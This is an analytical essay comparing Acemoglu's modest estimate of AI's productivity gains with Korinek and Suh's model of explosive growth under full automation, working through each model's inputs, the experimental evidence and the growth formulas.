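The main problem is that the 175 percent is a productivity gain, while Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage by which costs fall, which cannot exceed 100. A worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time, and using 64 percent lowers the result from 20 to about 7 percent. Entering the productivity gain directly would be right only if the economy could absorb nearly three times as much of the affected work without any fall in its price. With σ at 0.5, the full formula for combining tasks gives about 8.5 percent.

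Two other steps push the result up. Merali drops Acemoglu's 23 percent share for work that is profitable to automate; restoring it would cut the 7 percent to 1.7 percent. He also places the workers without AI at month zero, November 2022, when estimating the yearly trend, so part of the 8 percent may reflect the difference between having AI and having none, which the 81.3 percent already includes. Using the fifth year is cautious, though, since a gain over ten years should reflect the models available at the end.

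Even if this experiment measured the saving correctly, the result would be hard to apply to all exposed work. The tasks were short and self-contained, and participants didn't have to wait for colleagues or search company records. Merali acknowledges that corporate projects often take days.

### Results from real workplaces

Experiments on people's ordinary work avoid some of these problems and have generally found smaller gains. One is the customer service study that Acemoglu used, which tested an assistant that ran on an early OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. The 14 percent he took from it may be too low for the long run, since Aghion and Bunel describe a gain of almost 14 percent in the first month that settled at about 25 percent after three months. Using 25 percent would raise Acemoglu's average saving to about 33 percent and his TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.80 percent.

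Kevin Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials with nearly 4,900 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks. The trials began in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. The gain is less than half the one Peng and colleagues found in their web server experiment.

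In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 developers worked through 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. Sixteen people working on familiar code are a narrow sample, but their mistake about their own speed is a reason to distrust estimates of time saved that aren't based on measurement, including Claude's.

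Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first study were about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they held back tasks they might have had to do by hand. METR thought the true gain was probably larger for that reason. This is a serious problem for such studies, because the withheld tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most.

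Field evidence also lags the technology by a year or more. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, the economist Alex Imas wrote that coding agents such as Claude Code could automate a very wide range of tasks but were too new to appear in the data.

### The calculation with newer inputs

The table below illustrates how the formula responds to newer inputs and is not a forecast. Each of the three middle rows changes one input and keeps Acemoglu's values for the rest. The last row changes all three.

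| Input changed | Calculation | TFP gain, ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Exposed share: 40%, from Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 1.33% | 0.13% |
| Portion that pays: 50%, from Aghion and Bunel | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 1.44% | 0.14% |
| Time saved: 45%, from Merali | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.45 × 0.535 | 1.11% | 0.11% |
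| All three | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.535 | 4.8% | 0.47% |

Each change alone leaves the gain below 1.5 percent, but together they multiply Acemoglu's estimate by seven. If capital again grows as fast as output, GDP rises by about 8.4 percent over the decade, or 0.8 percent a year. That would be large compared with recent productivity growth, but far below 18 percent a year.

The share of exposed work that is profitable to automate is the least certain of the three inputs. Li and colleagues' revised figure for vision tasks, 11 percent when each firm acts alone, would reduce the last row from 4.8 to 1.1 percent. Merali's assumption that all exposed work is profitable to automate would raise it to 9.6 percent. The share for office work seems likely to be well above 23 percent, because a language model subscription costs a small fraction of a salary, although companies still have to pay for integration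 and checking.

The inputs also depend on each other. A broader definition of exposure adds tasks that AI does less well, and an experiment on tasks that suit a chatbot overstates the saving on those added tasks. This biases the last row upward. But all three inputs come from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then, which biases it downward.

### Gains that the formula leaves out

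Some critics object mainly to the channels Acemoglu excluded rather than to his inputs. One such channel is the deepening of automation, meaning better machines for tasks that are already automated. His only stated reason for excluding it is that generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. That applies to chatbots, but the same neural network design is also used in robots, self-driving cars and systems that detect credit card fraud. The critics add that much of the growth of the second industrial revolution came from better machines in already mechanised work, such as steelmaking.

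As an illustration, if AI lowered costs by 5 percent in already automated work worth 15 percent of GDP, the formula would give a TFP gain of 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75 percent, more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. He has no evidence that the real figure is close to zero, and his critics haven't measured it.

The objection about new tasks is that Acemoglu estimates the effect of only the harmful ones, although his earlier work with Restrepo made useful new tasks central to wage growth. His view of the industry's priorities is a reason to doubt that useful tasks will arrive quickly, but a forecast of total productivity needs some allowance for them. It is fairer to read his 0.66 percent as the gain from doing existing work more cheaply.

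### Acemoglu's views in 2026

Acemoglu's estimates in 2026 were close to those in his 2024 paper, although the decade he was forecasting now began with much more capable models. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview for *Fortune*, gives his estimate as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade. He expected firms to automate about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, equivalent to a 1 or 1.5 percent increase in GDP.

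Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubted it was near. He thinks current models can't sense the mood of a room or connect distant ideas, and fail where human judgement matters most. He saw more promise in new tasks, meaning services that workers could not offer before. So he accepts that near-complete automation could have very large effects, and disagrees with the more dramatic forecasts mainly about when AI will be capable of it.

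He was less sceptical in some other remarks that summer. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, a *Washington Post* newsletter, that the acceleration of AI around the turn of the year had surprised him, and that agents had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He called it unrealistic that they would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But he said that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. If firms automated all of that 10 percent and cut the cost of those tasks by his usual 14.4 percent, TFP would rise by 1.4 percent, more than double his published figure.

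In an essay published the same month in *The Humanist Review of AI*, Acemoglu gives a lower number, less than 5 percent, for the share of work in which he expects AI to be able to fully replace people over ten years. The 5 percent figure comes from Huxiu's Chinese translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). The two numbers can be consistent, since AI may be able to do a task long before a firm can safely leave it to a machine. His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was about 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor market fit and incompatible software.

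Acemoglu also continued to criticize what the industry builds. The MIT Stone Center quotes him as calling it "a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people, when developers should design them to improve what people can do. In October 2026 he posted questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. According to *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the first question was whether the danger lies in superintelligence or in "distorted intelligence", Acemoglu's term for models that follow badly specified goals in harmful ways. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses. Gans replied that this would prevent people from experimenting to discover what AI is good for, and that society could learn to manage problems as they appear. The second question was about who should decide the direction of AI. On that question, Acemoglu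 agreed that the technology is "potentially very important and transformative".

In July Acemoglu had also signed *We Must Act Now*, a public statement on AI and the economy. Korinek was one of its four organisers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The statement, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), opens with "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. They call for studying the economics of such AI and steering it towards complementing people.

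The statement contains no growth rate or probability, so someone who expects a gain of 0.55 percent can sign it without contradiction. Acemoglu said he signed because of the last part. In a post on X quoted by Axios, he wrote that the industry's focus on AGI amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work, and that redirecting it "must be a first priority". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to asking policymakers to act before they have any idea what they are doing.

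## How automation produces explosive growth in the Korinek and Suh model

Acemoglu's formula estimates the effect of a small improvement to an economy that otherwise stays the same. Korinek and Suh model an economy over decades, as machines take over one task after another and households invest part of the output in more machines. Growth becomes explosive in their model once machines can do so many tasks that adding capital raises output almost in proportion, even with a fixed number of workers.

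### Complexity and the automation index

Korinek and Suh measure the complexity, i, of an atomistic task by the number of basic arithmetic operations a machine needs to carry it out. This measure reflects how hard a task is for machines, which often differs from how hard it is for people. Adding two numbers takes a computer a single operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a lot of computation.

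The automation index, I, which marks the limit of what machines can do, grows at a constant rate g from its starting value:

$$I=I_0\,e^{gt}$$

This exponential form reflects both Moore's law and the growth in the computation that developers use to train leading AI systems, which had doubled about every six months. Korinek later combined that growth with improvements in algorithms and estimated that "effective compute" grew roughly tenfold every year.

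The speed of automation depends on both how fast the index rises and how many tasks lie at each level of complexity. Korinek and Suh consider two kinds of task distribution. A bounded distribution has a most complex human task, which the index eventually passes, and from then on the automated share, Φ, equals one. In a distribution with an endless tail, some tasks always lie beyond the index, so Φ approaches one but never reaches it. They use a Pareto distribution for the tail, so the share of tasks left to people in the model shrinks by the same percentage every year.

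### The production function

Output combines all the tasks with the formula from the office example, extended from two tasks to a continuous range:

$$Y=A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Y is output and y(i) is the amount of a task of complexity i. The integral adds up all the tasks, weighting each level of complexity by its share of tasks. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and A is the general level of productivity. For tasks below the index, y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i), the capital plus the labour assigned to the task. Tasks above the index use only labour, so y(i) = ℓ(i). The economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, with L fixed at one.

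Suppose machines do all the tasks they can and people do the rest. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. With σ at 0.5, the production function simplifies to

$$Y=\frac{A}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K}+\dfrac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}}$$

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with A = 0.5, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608, so machines do 61 percent of atomistic tasks. Output is then 2.14, and workers receive 66 percent of it. If capital became unlimited, the first term in the denominator would vanish and output would rise to 3.25. At this level of automation, investment could therefore raise output by at most about half, because people still have to do 39 percent of the tasks.

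### When labour stops being scarce

At these starting values, each automated task gets 7.6 units of capital and each human task only 2.6 units of labour. Korinek and Suh describe labour as scarce in this situation, and people do only what machines cannot. As automation proceeds, the same capital has to cover more tasks while workers concentrate on fewer. The two amounts become equal when K/Φ = L/(1 − Φ), or

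$$\Phi=\frac{K}{K+L}$$

With the starting capital stock, this threshold is 82 percent. Beyond it, keeping everyone in the human-only tasks would be wasteful, because those tasks would have more labour than the automated tasks have capital. Some people therefore work alongside machines in tasks that machines can also do. Every task now gets the same input, K + L, and output becomes

$$Y=A(K+L)$$

The elasticity σ drops out because all tasks expand together. The threshold does not depend on σ either, so labour stops being scarce at the same point however poorly one task substitutes for another. Wages collapse at that point, while machines still cannot do some of the tasks.

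Automation on its own has a limited effect on output. If the capital stock stayed at 4.6, output would rise 31 percent, from 2.14 to 2.80, by the time the economy reached the threshold, and further automation would add nothing. Automation has a much larger effect on how much new capital adds to output. At the start, an extra unit of capital adds 0.16 units of output a year, and this amount falls as capital accumulates because more machines are used for the same tasks. Past the threshold, an extra unit adds 0.5 units a year, however much capital the economy already has.

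In an AK model, output is proportional to capital. AK models belong to endogenous growth theory, which economists developed in the 1980s. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains, older models predicted that output per person would stop growing unless technology improved for reasons outside the model. In an AK model, investment alone can sustain growth forever.

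But the threshold, K/(K + L), rises as capital accumulates, so the economy stays past it only if automation keeps up. With 99 units of capital and one unit of labor, machines must be able to do 99 percent of tasks. Once machines can do all tasks, the economy stays past the threshold no matter how much capital accumulates.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

The growth rate depends on how much households choose to invest. A household can consume a unit of output now or invest it and consume more later. Korinek and Suh use a standard result for a household that makes this choice as well as it can:

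$$\text{growth of consumption}=\frac{\text{return on capital}-\rho-\delta}{\eta}$$

The return on capital is what an extra unit of capital adds to output in a year. Depreciation, δ, is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and ρ is the rate at which households discount the future. The last parameter, η, measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption. When η is high, households that expect to be richer spend more now and save less.

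Korinek and Suh set ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.1 and η at 2. At the start of the simulations, the return is 0.16, so consumption grows by (0.16 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 1 percent a year. Once labour is no longer scarce, the return equals A:

$$\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta}=\frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2}=0.18$$

In the long run, labour becomes negligible beside the growing stock of capital, and output and capital grow at the same 18 percent as consumption. The rate is constant because A is constant. The rate would keep rising if AI also raised A by automating research. Growth would eventually stop if land or minerals in fixed supply became scarce and nothing raised A.

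Growth of 18 percent a year requires households to save 56 percent of output. With output close to AK, capital grows at the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, and 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. At the start of the simulation, replacing worn-out capital and expanding the stock by 1 percent a year takes 24 percent of output. If households kept saving 24 percent after full automation, growth would settle at 2 percent a year, about the same as in the business-as-usual scenario.

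So full automation makes fast growth possible, and doubling the saving rate then produces it. Without automation, extra saving would speed up growth only temporarily, because each new machine would add less than the one before. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek conclude that a fully automated economy grows rapidly unless the saving rate is negligible or A is very low. With the Korinek and Suh parameters, though, even a saving rate of 20 percent is too low, because investment would only replace the capital that wears out.

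Korinek and Suh have a reason to expect more saving, because the return on capital after depreciation rises from 6 to 40 percent a year in their model. The shift of income from workers to owners of capital might also increase saving. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live mainly on wages. But they also cite models in which retirees, who want to spend soon, own most of the capital. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household, so it leaves out these differences.

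### The four scenarios

The simulations share the same parameters and starting point, and differ only in the distribution of task complexity. For three of them, the share of tasks that only people can do develops as follows:

| Scenario | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 39% | 37% | 35% | 32% |
| AGI in 20 years | 39% | 29% | 20% | 0% |
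| AGI in five years | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth approaches 2 percent a year because, in the simplified production function, labour limits output to AL/(1 − Φ)². When the human share of tasks, 1 − Φ, falls by 1 percent a year, its square falls by about 2 percent, so the limit rises by about 2 percent. Capital accumulates at the same pace. Since A stays constant, all the growth comes from automation and the investment it attracts.

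In the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh use a bounded distribution in which the automated share rises at a constant rate of about 2 percentage points a year. Growth picks up as the return on capital increases and then settles at 18 percent. They prove that output along the way must lie between what the original capital stock would produce and what the economy would produce if capital adjusted instantly to every advance in automation. With their parameters, output after ten years must be between 31 and 250 percent above its starting level. Acemoglu's reading, a gain of 100 percent, falls within this range.

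In the five-year scenario, the automated share rises by almost 8 percentage points a year. The economy passes the threshold after about three years, and growth accelerates sooner, but the long-run rate is again 18 percent.

In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks to people. For example, AI might quickly take over cognitive work while law or custom keeps some tasks with people. Korinek and Suh model this as a weighted mixture of the bounded and endless distributions. The burst pushes the economy past the threshold, and capital accumulates quickly. By about year nine, there is so much capital that the remaining human tasks are scarce again, and growth then slows towards the pace at which machines take over the tail.

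The fast phase can change the economy a lot even without full automation. Suppose a burst of automation left 10 percent of tasks to people, and machines then took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Under the model's production function, output could rise to about eleven times its starting level before growth fell back to around 2 percent a year. That increase would take more than a decade of growth at 18 percent a year.

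An endless tail doesn't rule out permanent explosive growth either. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth is the smaller of two rates:

$$\frac{\text{yearly rate of automation}}{1-\sigma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta}$$

With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives 2 percent growth, and automating 5 percent gives 10 percent. At 9 percent or more, growth reaches the full 18 percent, even though there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. Output therefore depends more on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks than on whether it ever reaches zero.

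All four simulations assume that capital can move freely into newly automated tasks. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in an extension where each piece of capital suits only one task. After a sudden advance in AI, firms must first build the computing capacity to use it. That capacity earns very high returns while it is scarce, and the returns fall to the normal level as firms build more. This shortage delays growth but doesn't change the long-run rate.

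The parameters and results have stayed the same since March 2024. The abstract has two wordings, both of which existed by then. In one, lasting wage growth depends on a "sufficiently thick infinite tail" of complex tasks, while in the National Bureau of Economic Research version it depends on automation being slow enough. The paper with the first wording is dated March 2024, and the blog Marginal Revolution quoted the second that month. The copy that the Centre for the Governance of AI hosts as *AGI Scenarios* has identical parameters, and Korinek repeated the growth rates of 2 and 18 percent in September 2024.

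### How much depends on A

Korinek and Suh describe A = 0.5 as standard in the literature, along with their values for ρ, η, δ and σ. For A, this is hard to accept, because after full automation A is the amount that a unit of capital produces in a year without any human work, and nobody has observed an economy like that. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. At A = 0.5, the machines could build half their own number in a year if they made nothing else, while a tenth of the existing stock wore out.

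Lower values of A reduce growth sharply. With the other parameters unchanged, growth is (0.3 − 0.14)/2, or 8 percent a year, when A = 0.3. It is 3 percent when A = 0.2 and zero when A = 0.14.

Present-day data cannot settle the value. In the model, an economy with a low A and few automated tasks can look exactly like one with a high A and many. Each row of the table below starts with the same labour share, return on capital and ratio of capital to output as the Korinek and Suh simulations:

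| A | Tasks already automated | Time for capital to double if all output is reinvested | Growth after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86% | 0.8 years | 43% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.7 years | 18% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 3.5 years | 8% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 6.9 years | 3% |

Choosing between the rows requires knowing what fraction of atomistic tasks machines do today, and nobody has counted these tasks. Korinek and Suh chose the 61 percent, together with the capital stock, to reproduce a labour share of 66 percent, without measuring the fraction.

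The doubling time is probably a better guide. In a late 2025 lecture, transcribed as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek recommended asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. He said "I have no idea" whether growth would be 20 or 50 percent. The relevant doubling time covers the whole chain of production, including the power plants, mines and factories that supply the robots, so a fast assembly line for robots would not by itself justify a high A.

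The other parameters also affect growth, though less than A does. If η were 3, growth after full automation would be 12 percent, and if it were 1, growth would be 36 percent. Depreciation of 20 percent a year, which might suit an economy full of computer chips that quickly become outdated, would lower growth to 13 percent. Growth still rises well above 2 percent under most of these changes, but not if A is near 0.2, so the 18 percent figure is best read as an example.

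### The case for a bounded distribution

Korinek and Suh justify the bounded distribution with the brain's finite computing capacity, citing a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. Korinek stated the premise in his slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024): "what our brain does is computation". If so, no human task can require more computation than a brain can supply, and machines with steadily growing computing power should eventually be able to do every human task.

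Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, treated the idea that the brain's abilities are limited as one of two competing views. On the other view, those abilities are effectively unlimited, and workers can always move on to more complex tasks. He added that if there is a limit, AI is catching up fast. A year later, he wrote that the complexity of leading models was rapidly approaching the best estimates for the brain's neural networks. He also cited a mathematical result that neural networks can in theory perform any information-processing task arbitrarily well, given enough resources and training data.

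Ranking tasks by computation alone leaves out the condition about training data. Diagnosing a persistent cough, Acemoglu's example of a hard-to-learn task, might need little computation once a system has learned how to do it. Because the human brain is finite, some finite amount of computation is enough for the tasks people do, but developers may not find the right program or collect the right data.

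Korinek and Suh's mathematical results also hold for other measures of complexity, because the production function requires only an order in which machines take over tasks. But their argument for a bounded distribution is based on the brain's finite capacity for computation. If tasks are ranked by lack of data or by legal barriers instead, the bounded distribution needs a different justification.

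Korinek and Suh define a task's complexity as the computation needed to carry it out, but one of the trends they use to motivate the index is the computation needed to train a model. The two are related, since larger training runs have produced more capable models, but training computation does not measure how much computation a task requires. This mismatch hardly affects the simulations, because their dates for full automation come from Hinton's remark and not from any estimate of computing power.

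A more serious simplification is that computation determines whether a machine can do a task in the model, but not how much capital the task takes. Once the index passes a very complex task, a unit of capital does it as productively as it does simple arithmetic. In reality, the most complex tasks would probably need far more chips and electricity. If the last tenth of tasks took ten times as much capital as the others, growth after full automation would be about 10 percent instead of 18. If they took a hundred times as much, growth would be roughly zero at first. Growth would rise as computing became cheaper, but the economy could spend years able to automate every task without growing as fast as the model predicts.

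Some tasks may stay with people for reasons unrelated to ability. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work society may choose not to automate. Korinek adds therapy and childcare, where customers want a human being, and sports, where spectators want to watch people compete. He expects many of these barriers to weaken as machines improve. Those that last create an endless tail even if the brain is finite, which makes the burst scenario a better description than full automation.

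Physical work is the largest gap between AGI as most developers use the term and full automation in the model. Korinek and Suh argue that computation is a major obstacle to automating physical tasks too, which is why robots struggle with movements that children find easy. But a robot also needs a body, and none of the paper's five extensions models physical tasks separately. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. He said that AI limited to such work should not be expected to make growth take off dramatically, but he expected it to attract heavy investment in automating the rest. He had also written that robots able to do any human task would probably take longer than five years, although AGI could help design them. The five-year scenario therefore requires robots to arrive sooner than he expected.

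## Why the two models give such different answers

The equations in the two models are nearly the same, including the elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Both assume that people use no tools in the tasks they keep. Acemoglu calls this "clearly unrealistic" but reports that a version with tools gives very similar results. His model is more general because the productivity of people and machines can vary from task to task. If all those productivities are equal, its production function becomes Korinek and Suh's.

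The gap therefore comes from what goes into the equations:

| | Acemoglu | Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tasks that AI affects | Worth 4.6% of GDP, within ten years | Half of the tasks people do within ten years, all within 20 |
| Saving on each task | 14.4%, based on experiments | 89% at the start, implied by the parameters |
| Capital | Grows as fast as GDP or somewhat faster | Grows as long as the return justifies it, in the end by 18% a year |
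| Time horizon | One gain, spread over ten years | No end date |
| Effect of AI on research | Left out | Left out of the scenarios, added in an extension |
| New tasks | Only harmful ones, estimated separately | None, since new jobs recombine old tasks |

The last two rows explain little of the gap, because neither headline figure includes faster research or useful new tasks. The 18 percent therefore does not depend on AI making scientific discoveries. The other differences explain more of the gap, and they reinforce each other.

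### The same automation in a different economy

One way to separate these differences is to put an amount of automation like Acemoglu's into the Korinek and Suh economy. At the start, 4.6 units of capital (K) and one unit of labour (L) produce output of 2.14. Machines do 60.8 percent of the tasks (Φ), and A is 0.5.

The wage, w, is what another unit of labour would add to output, and the return on capital, R, is what another unit of capital would add. With σ at 0.5, they are

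$$w=\frac{Y^2}{A}\left(\frac{1-\Phi}{L}\right)^2=1.40\qquad R=\frac{Y^2}{A}\left(\frac{\Phi}{K}\right)^2=0.16$$

A unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour in any task that machines can do. Capital costs 0.16 per unit and labour costs 1.40, so automating a task cuts its cost by 89 percent.

Now suppose machines take over 4.6 percent of the tasks people do. The automated share rises from 60.8 to 62.6 percent, and output rises 4.0 percent, to 2.22, if the capital stock stays the same. That gain is six times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent.

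This comparison is still slightly biased towards the lower figure. In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu described his 4.6 percent as a share of US tasks, but in his calculation it is a share of GDP. The tasks people do account for 66 percent of GDP in the example, so 4.6 percent of them are worth only 3.0 percent of GDP. Automating tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP would raise output by about 6 percent.

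Most of the 4.0 percent gain comes from the large saving. Acemoglu's method of multiplying the share of GDP by the saving gives 0.030 × 0.89, or 2.7 percent. The other 1.3 points arise because machines are so cheap that the economy does about three times as much of each automated task as before. Acemoglu's method leaves this out because it counts only the saving on work already done. The omission hardly matters when the saving is 14 percent, but here it is a third of the gain.

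### How much each task saves

Acemoglu based his estimate of the cost saving from automation on experiments with early chatbots. Korinek and Suh's saving follows from their choice of the productivity parameter A and their starting labour share, not from measurement.

The models also differ in which task is automated next. In Acemoglu's model, people can be doing a task because a machine would cost more, and when a machine does take over, it may be only slightly cheaper. In the Korinek and Suh model, machines are equally good at every task they can do, and only technical limits prevent further automation. The next task to be automated therefore brings the full 89 percent saving.

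The cost saving per task also affects how fast the economy grows after full automation. A large saving means capital is plentiful in the tasks machines can do, while the tasks left to people are expensive. Automating those tasks then raises the return on capital a lot. If machines save little on the next task, the return barely rises, and households have little reason to invest more.

The table below applies this link to savings from several sources. Each row starts with a labour share of 66 percent and a return on capital of 0.16, and changes A to match the saving. The other parameters are those of Korinek and Suh.

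| Saving on a newly automated task | Implied A | Growth per year after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Acemoglu, total cost) | 0.18 | 2% |
| 27% (Acemoglu, labour cost only) | 0.19 | 3% |
| 45% (Merali's experiment) | 0.23 | 5% |
| 80% (Claude's estimates of time saved) | 0.39 | 13% |
| 89% (Korinek and Suh) | 0.50 | 18% |

With either of Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings, growth would stay at 3 percent or less even if machines did every task. The 27 percent estimate is probably the fairer comparison, because people in this economy work without capital. So the two papers differ on more than how many tasks AI will take over and when.

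These rows are not forecasts, because the experiments and Claude's estimates concern people who work faster with AI, while the model requires the saving from a machine that works alone. Such a machine could save far more than 27 percent, because nobody has to be paid to supervise it, but it could save less in physical work, where robots are expensive. The calculation also assumes the same saving on every task. Still, measured savings from complete automation would be useful evidence about A, which the labour share and the return on capital cannot determine on their own.

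### Where Hulten's theorem stops working

Hulten's theorem weights each activity by its current share of the economy. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) work out what happens when a change is large enough to alter those shares. They compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. The theorem gives both the same weight, but a large loss of electricity would do much more damage than an equally large loss at Walmart.

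Their more accurate formula adds a second term:

$$\ln\frac{Y}{Y_0}\approx\lambda a+\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda}{da}\,a^2$$

Here Y₀ is the original output, λ is the activity's sales as a share of GDP, and a is the logarithm of its productivity gain. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second depends on dλ/da, which measures how the share changes as productivity improves. In an economy where workers can switch tasks freely and no task uses another's output, dλ/da equals λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1).

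With σ at 0.5, the second term is negative. The improved tasks get cheaper and account for a smaller share of spending, so further improvements in them add less to output. Suppose AI made tasks worth 40 percent of GDP ten times as productive. The first term alone implies a 2.5-fold rise in output. The full formula for combining tasks gives a 1.9-fold rise, because the improved tasks shrink from 40 to 17 percent of GDP.

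Acemoglu's inputs are too small for the second term to matter, but it matters when his formula is scaled up to very large changes. Baqaee and Farhi found that including it almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent. They also found that it lowered total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, through the Baumol effect.

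Automation has the same kind of diminishing gains when capital is fixed. In the Korinek and Suh model, each newly automated task draws capital away from the others, so machines become scarcer and automating the next task saves less. The saving is 89 percent at the start, 73 percent once machines have taken over a quarter of the tasks people do, and 20 percent once they have taken over half. It reaches zero soon afterwards, because labour is no longer scarce and costs the same as capital.

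The next table compares the actual gain in output with a straight-line projection, which extends the effect of the first small step of automation to larger steps. In the last column, households add capital until its return falls back to 0.16.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Straight-line projection | Capital fixed | Capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
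| 25% | 22% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 233% |
| 100% | 87% | 31% | no limit |

With fixed capital, the projection is accurate for small steps but far too high for full automation. When capital can grow, the projection is too low in every row. Correcting the curvature of Hulten's formula without letting capital respond would therefore make a forecast of full automation less accurate.

When only a little work is automated, capital responds similarly in the two models. New investment roughly doubles the gain in the first row, from 4.0 to 8.2 percent. In Acemoglu's calculation with a larger investment boom, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.56 percent, 2.4 times as large. The models differ when automation is extensive. After machines take over half of people's tasks, the capital stock has to more than quadruple before its return falls back to 0.16. The return stays at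 0.5 however much capital the economy has once machines do everything.

Baqaee and Farhi describe a similar effect for goods that are used to make more of the same good, and they note that capital works this way over time. In their simplest example, a 1 percent productivity gain initially raises output by 1 percent divided by labour's share of costs. Output rises by 1.5 percent when that share is two thirds and by 10 percent when it is a tenth, and the effect grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Automation lowers labour's share, so it can make later productivity gains raise output by more.

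How quickly the economy moves from the fixed-capital column to the last one depends on saving. If full automation arrived overnight and households saved as much as Korinek and Suh assume, output would pass the straight-line projection after about two years and be more than seven times its starting level after ten.

However, the return might not fall all the way to its earlier level. Acemoglu notes that standard growth models fix the long-run return that investors require, and so does the Korinek and Suh model when growth stops. But work he co-authored found that under more general assumptions about households, the required return tends to rise after automation. Investment would then stop earlier, and the gain would lie between the two columns.

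### The explosive case in Acemoglu's own model

Acemoglu's model can also produce unlimited output. It has no passage of time, but firms build machines out of the same final good that the machines help to produce. He remarks that total output could become infinite because "output linearly produces machines, which then produce output", and he assumes a condition to prevent this. With the general productivity terms set to one, his equation (9) is

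$$\int_0^I\left(\frac{\gamma_K(z)}{R(K)\,\rho(z)}\right)^{\sigma-1}dz<1$$

The integral covers the automated tasks, from 0 to I. For each task z, γ_K(z) is a machine's productivity and R(K)ρ(z) is its cost. The left side is capital's share of output, so the machines needed to produce a unit of output must cost less than that unit.

The condition prevents infinite output only when σ is above one. At 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses, a left side close to one means that machines are so expensive that paying for them takes nearly all output, and output falls towards zero. It stays finite at that elasticity for another reason, which is that people still do some of the tasks. If people are equally productive in all the tasks they keep, his equation for output simplifies, with σ at 0.5, to

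$$Y=\frac{A\,L\times\text{labour share}}{(\text{share of tasks left to people})^2}$$

This also holds in the Korinek and Suh economy, where 0.5 × 0.66 / 0.392² again gives 2.14. Halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples output if the labour share stays the same. As people's share of tasks approaches zero, output has no upper limit, provided that machines produce more than they cost.
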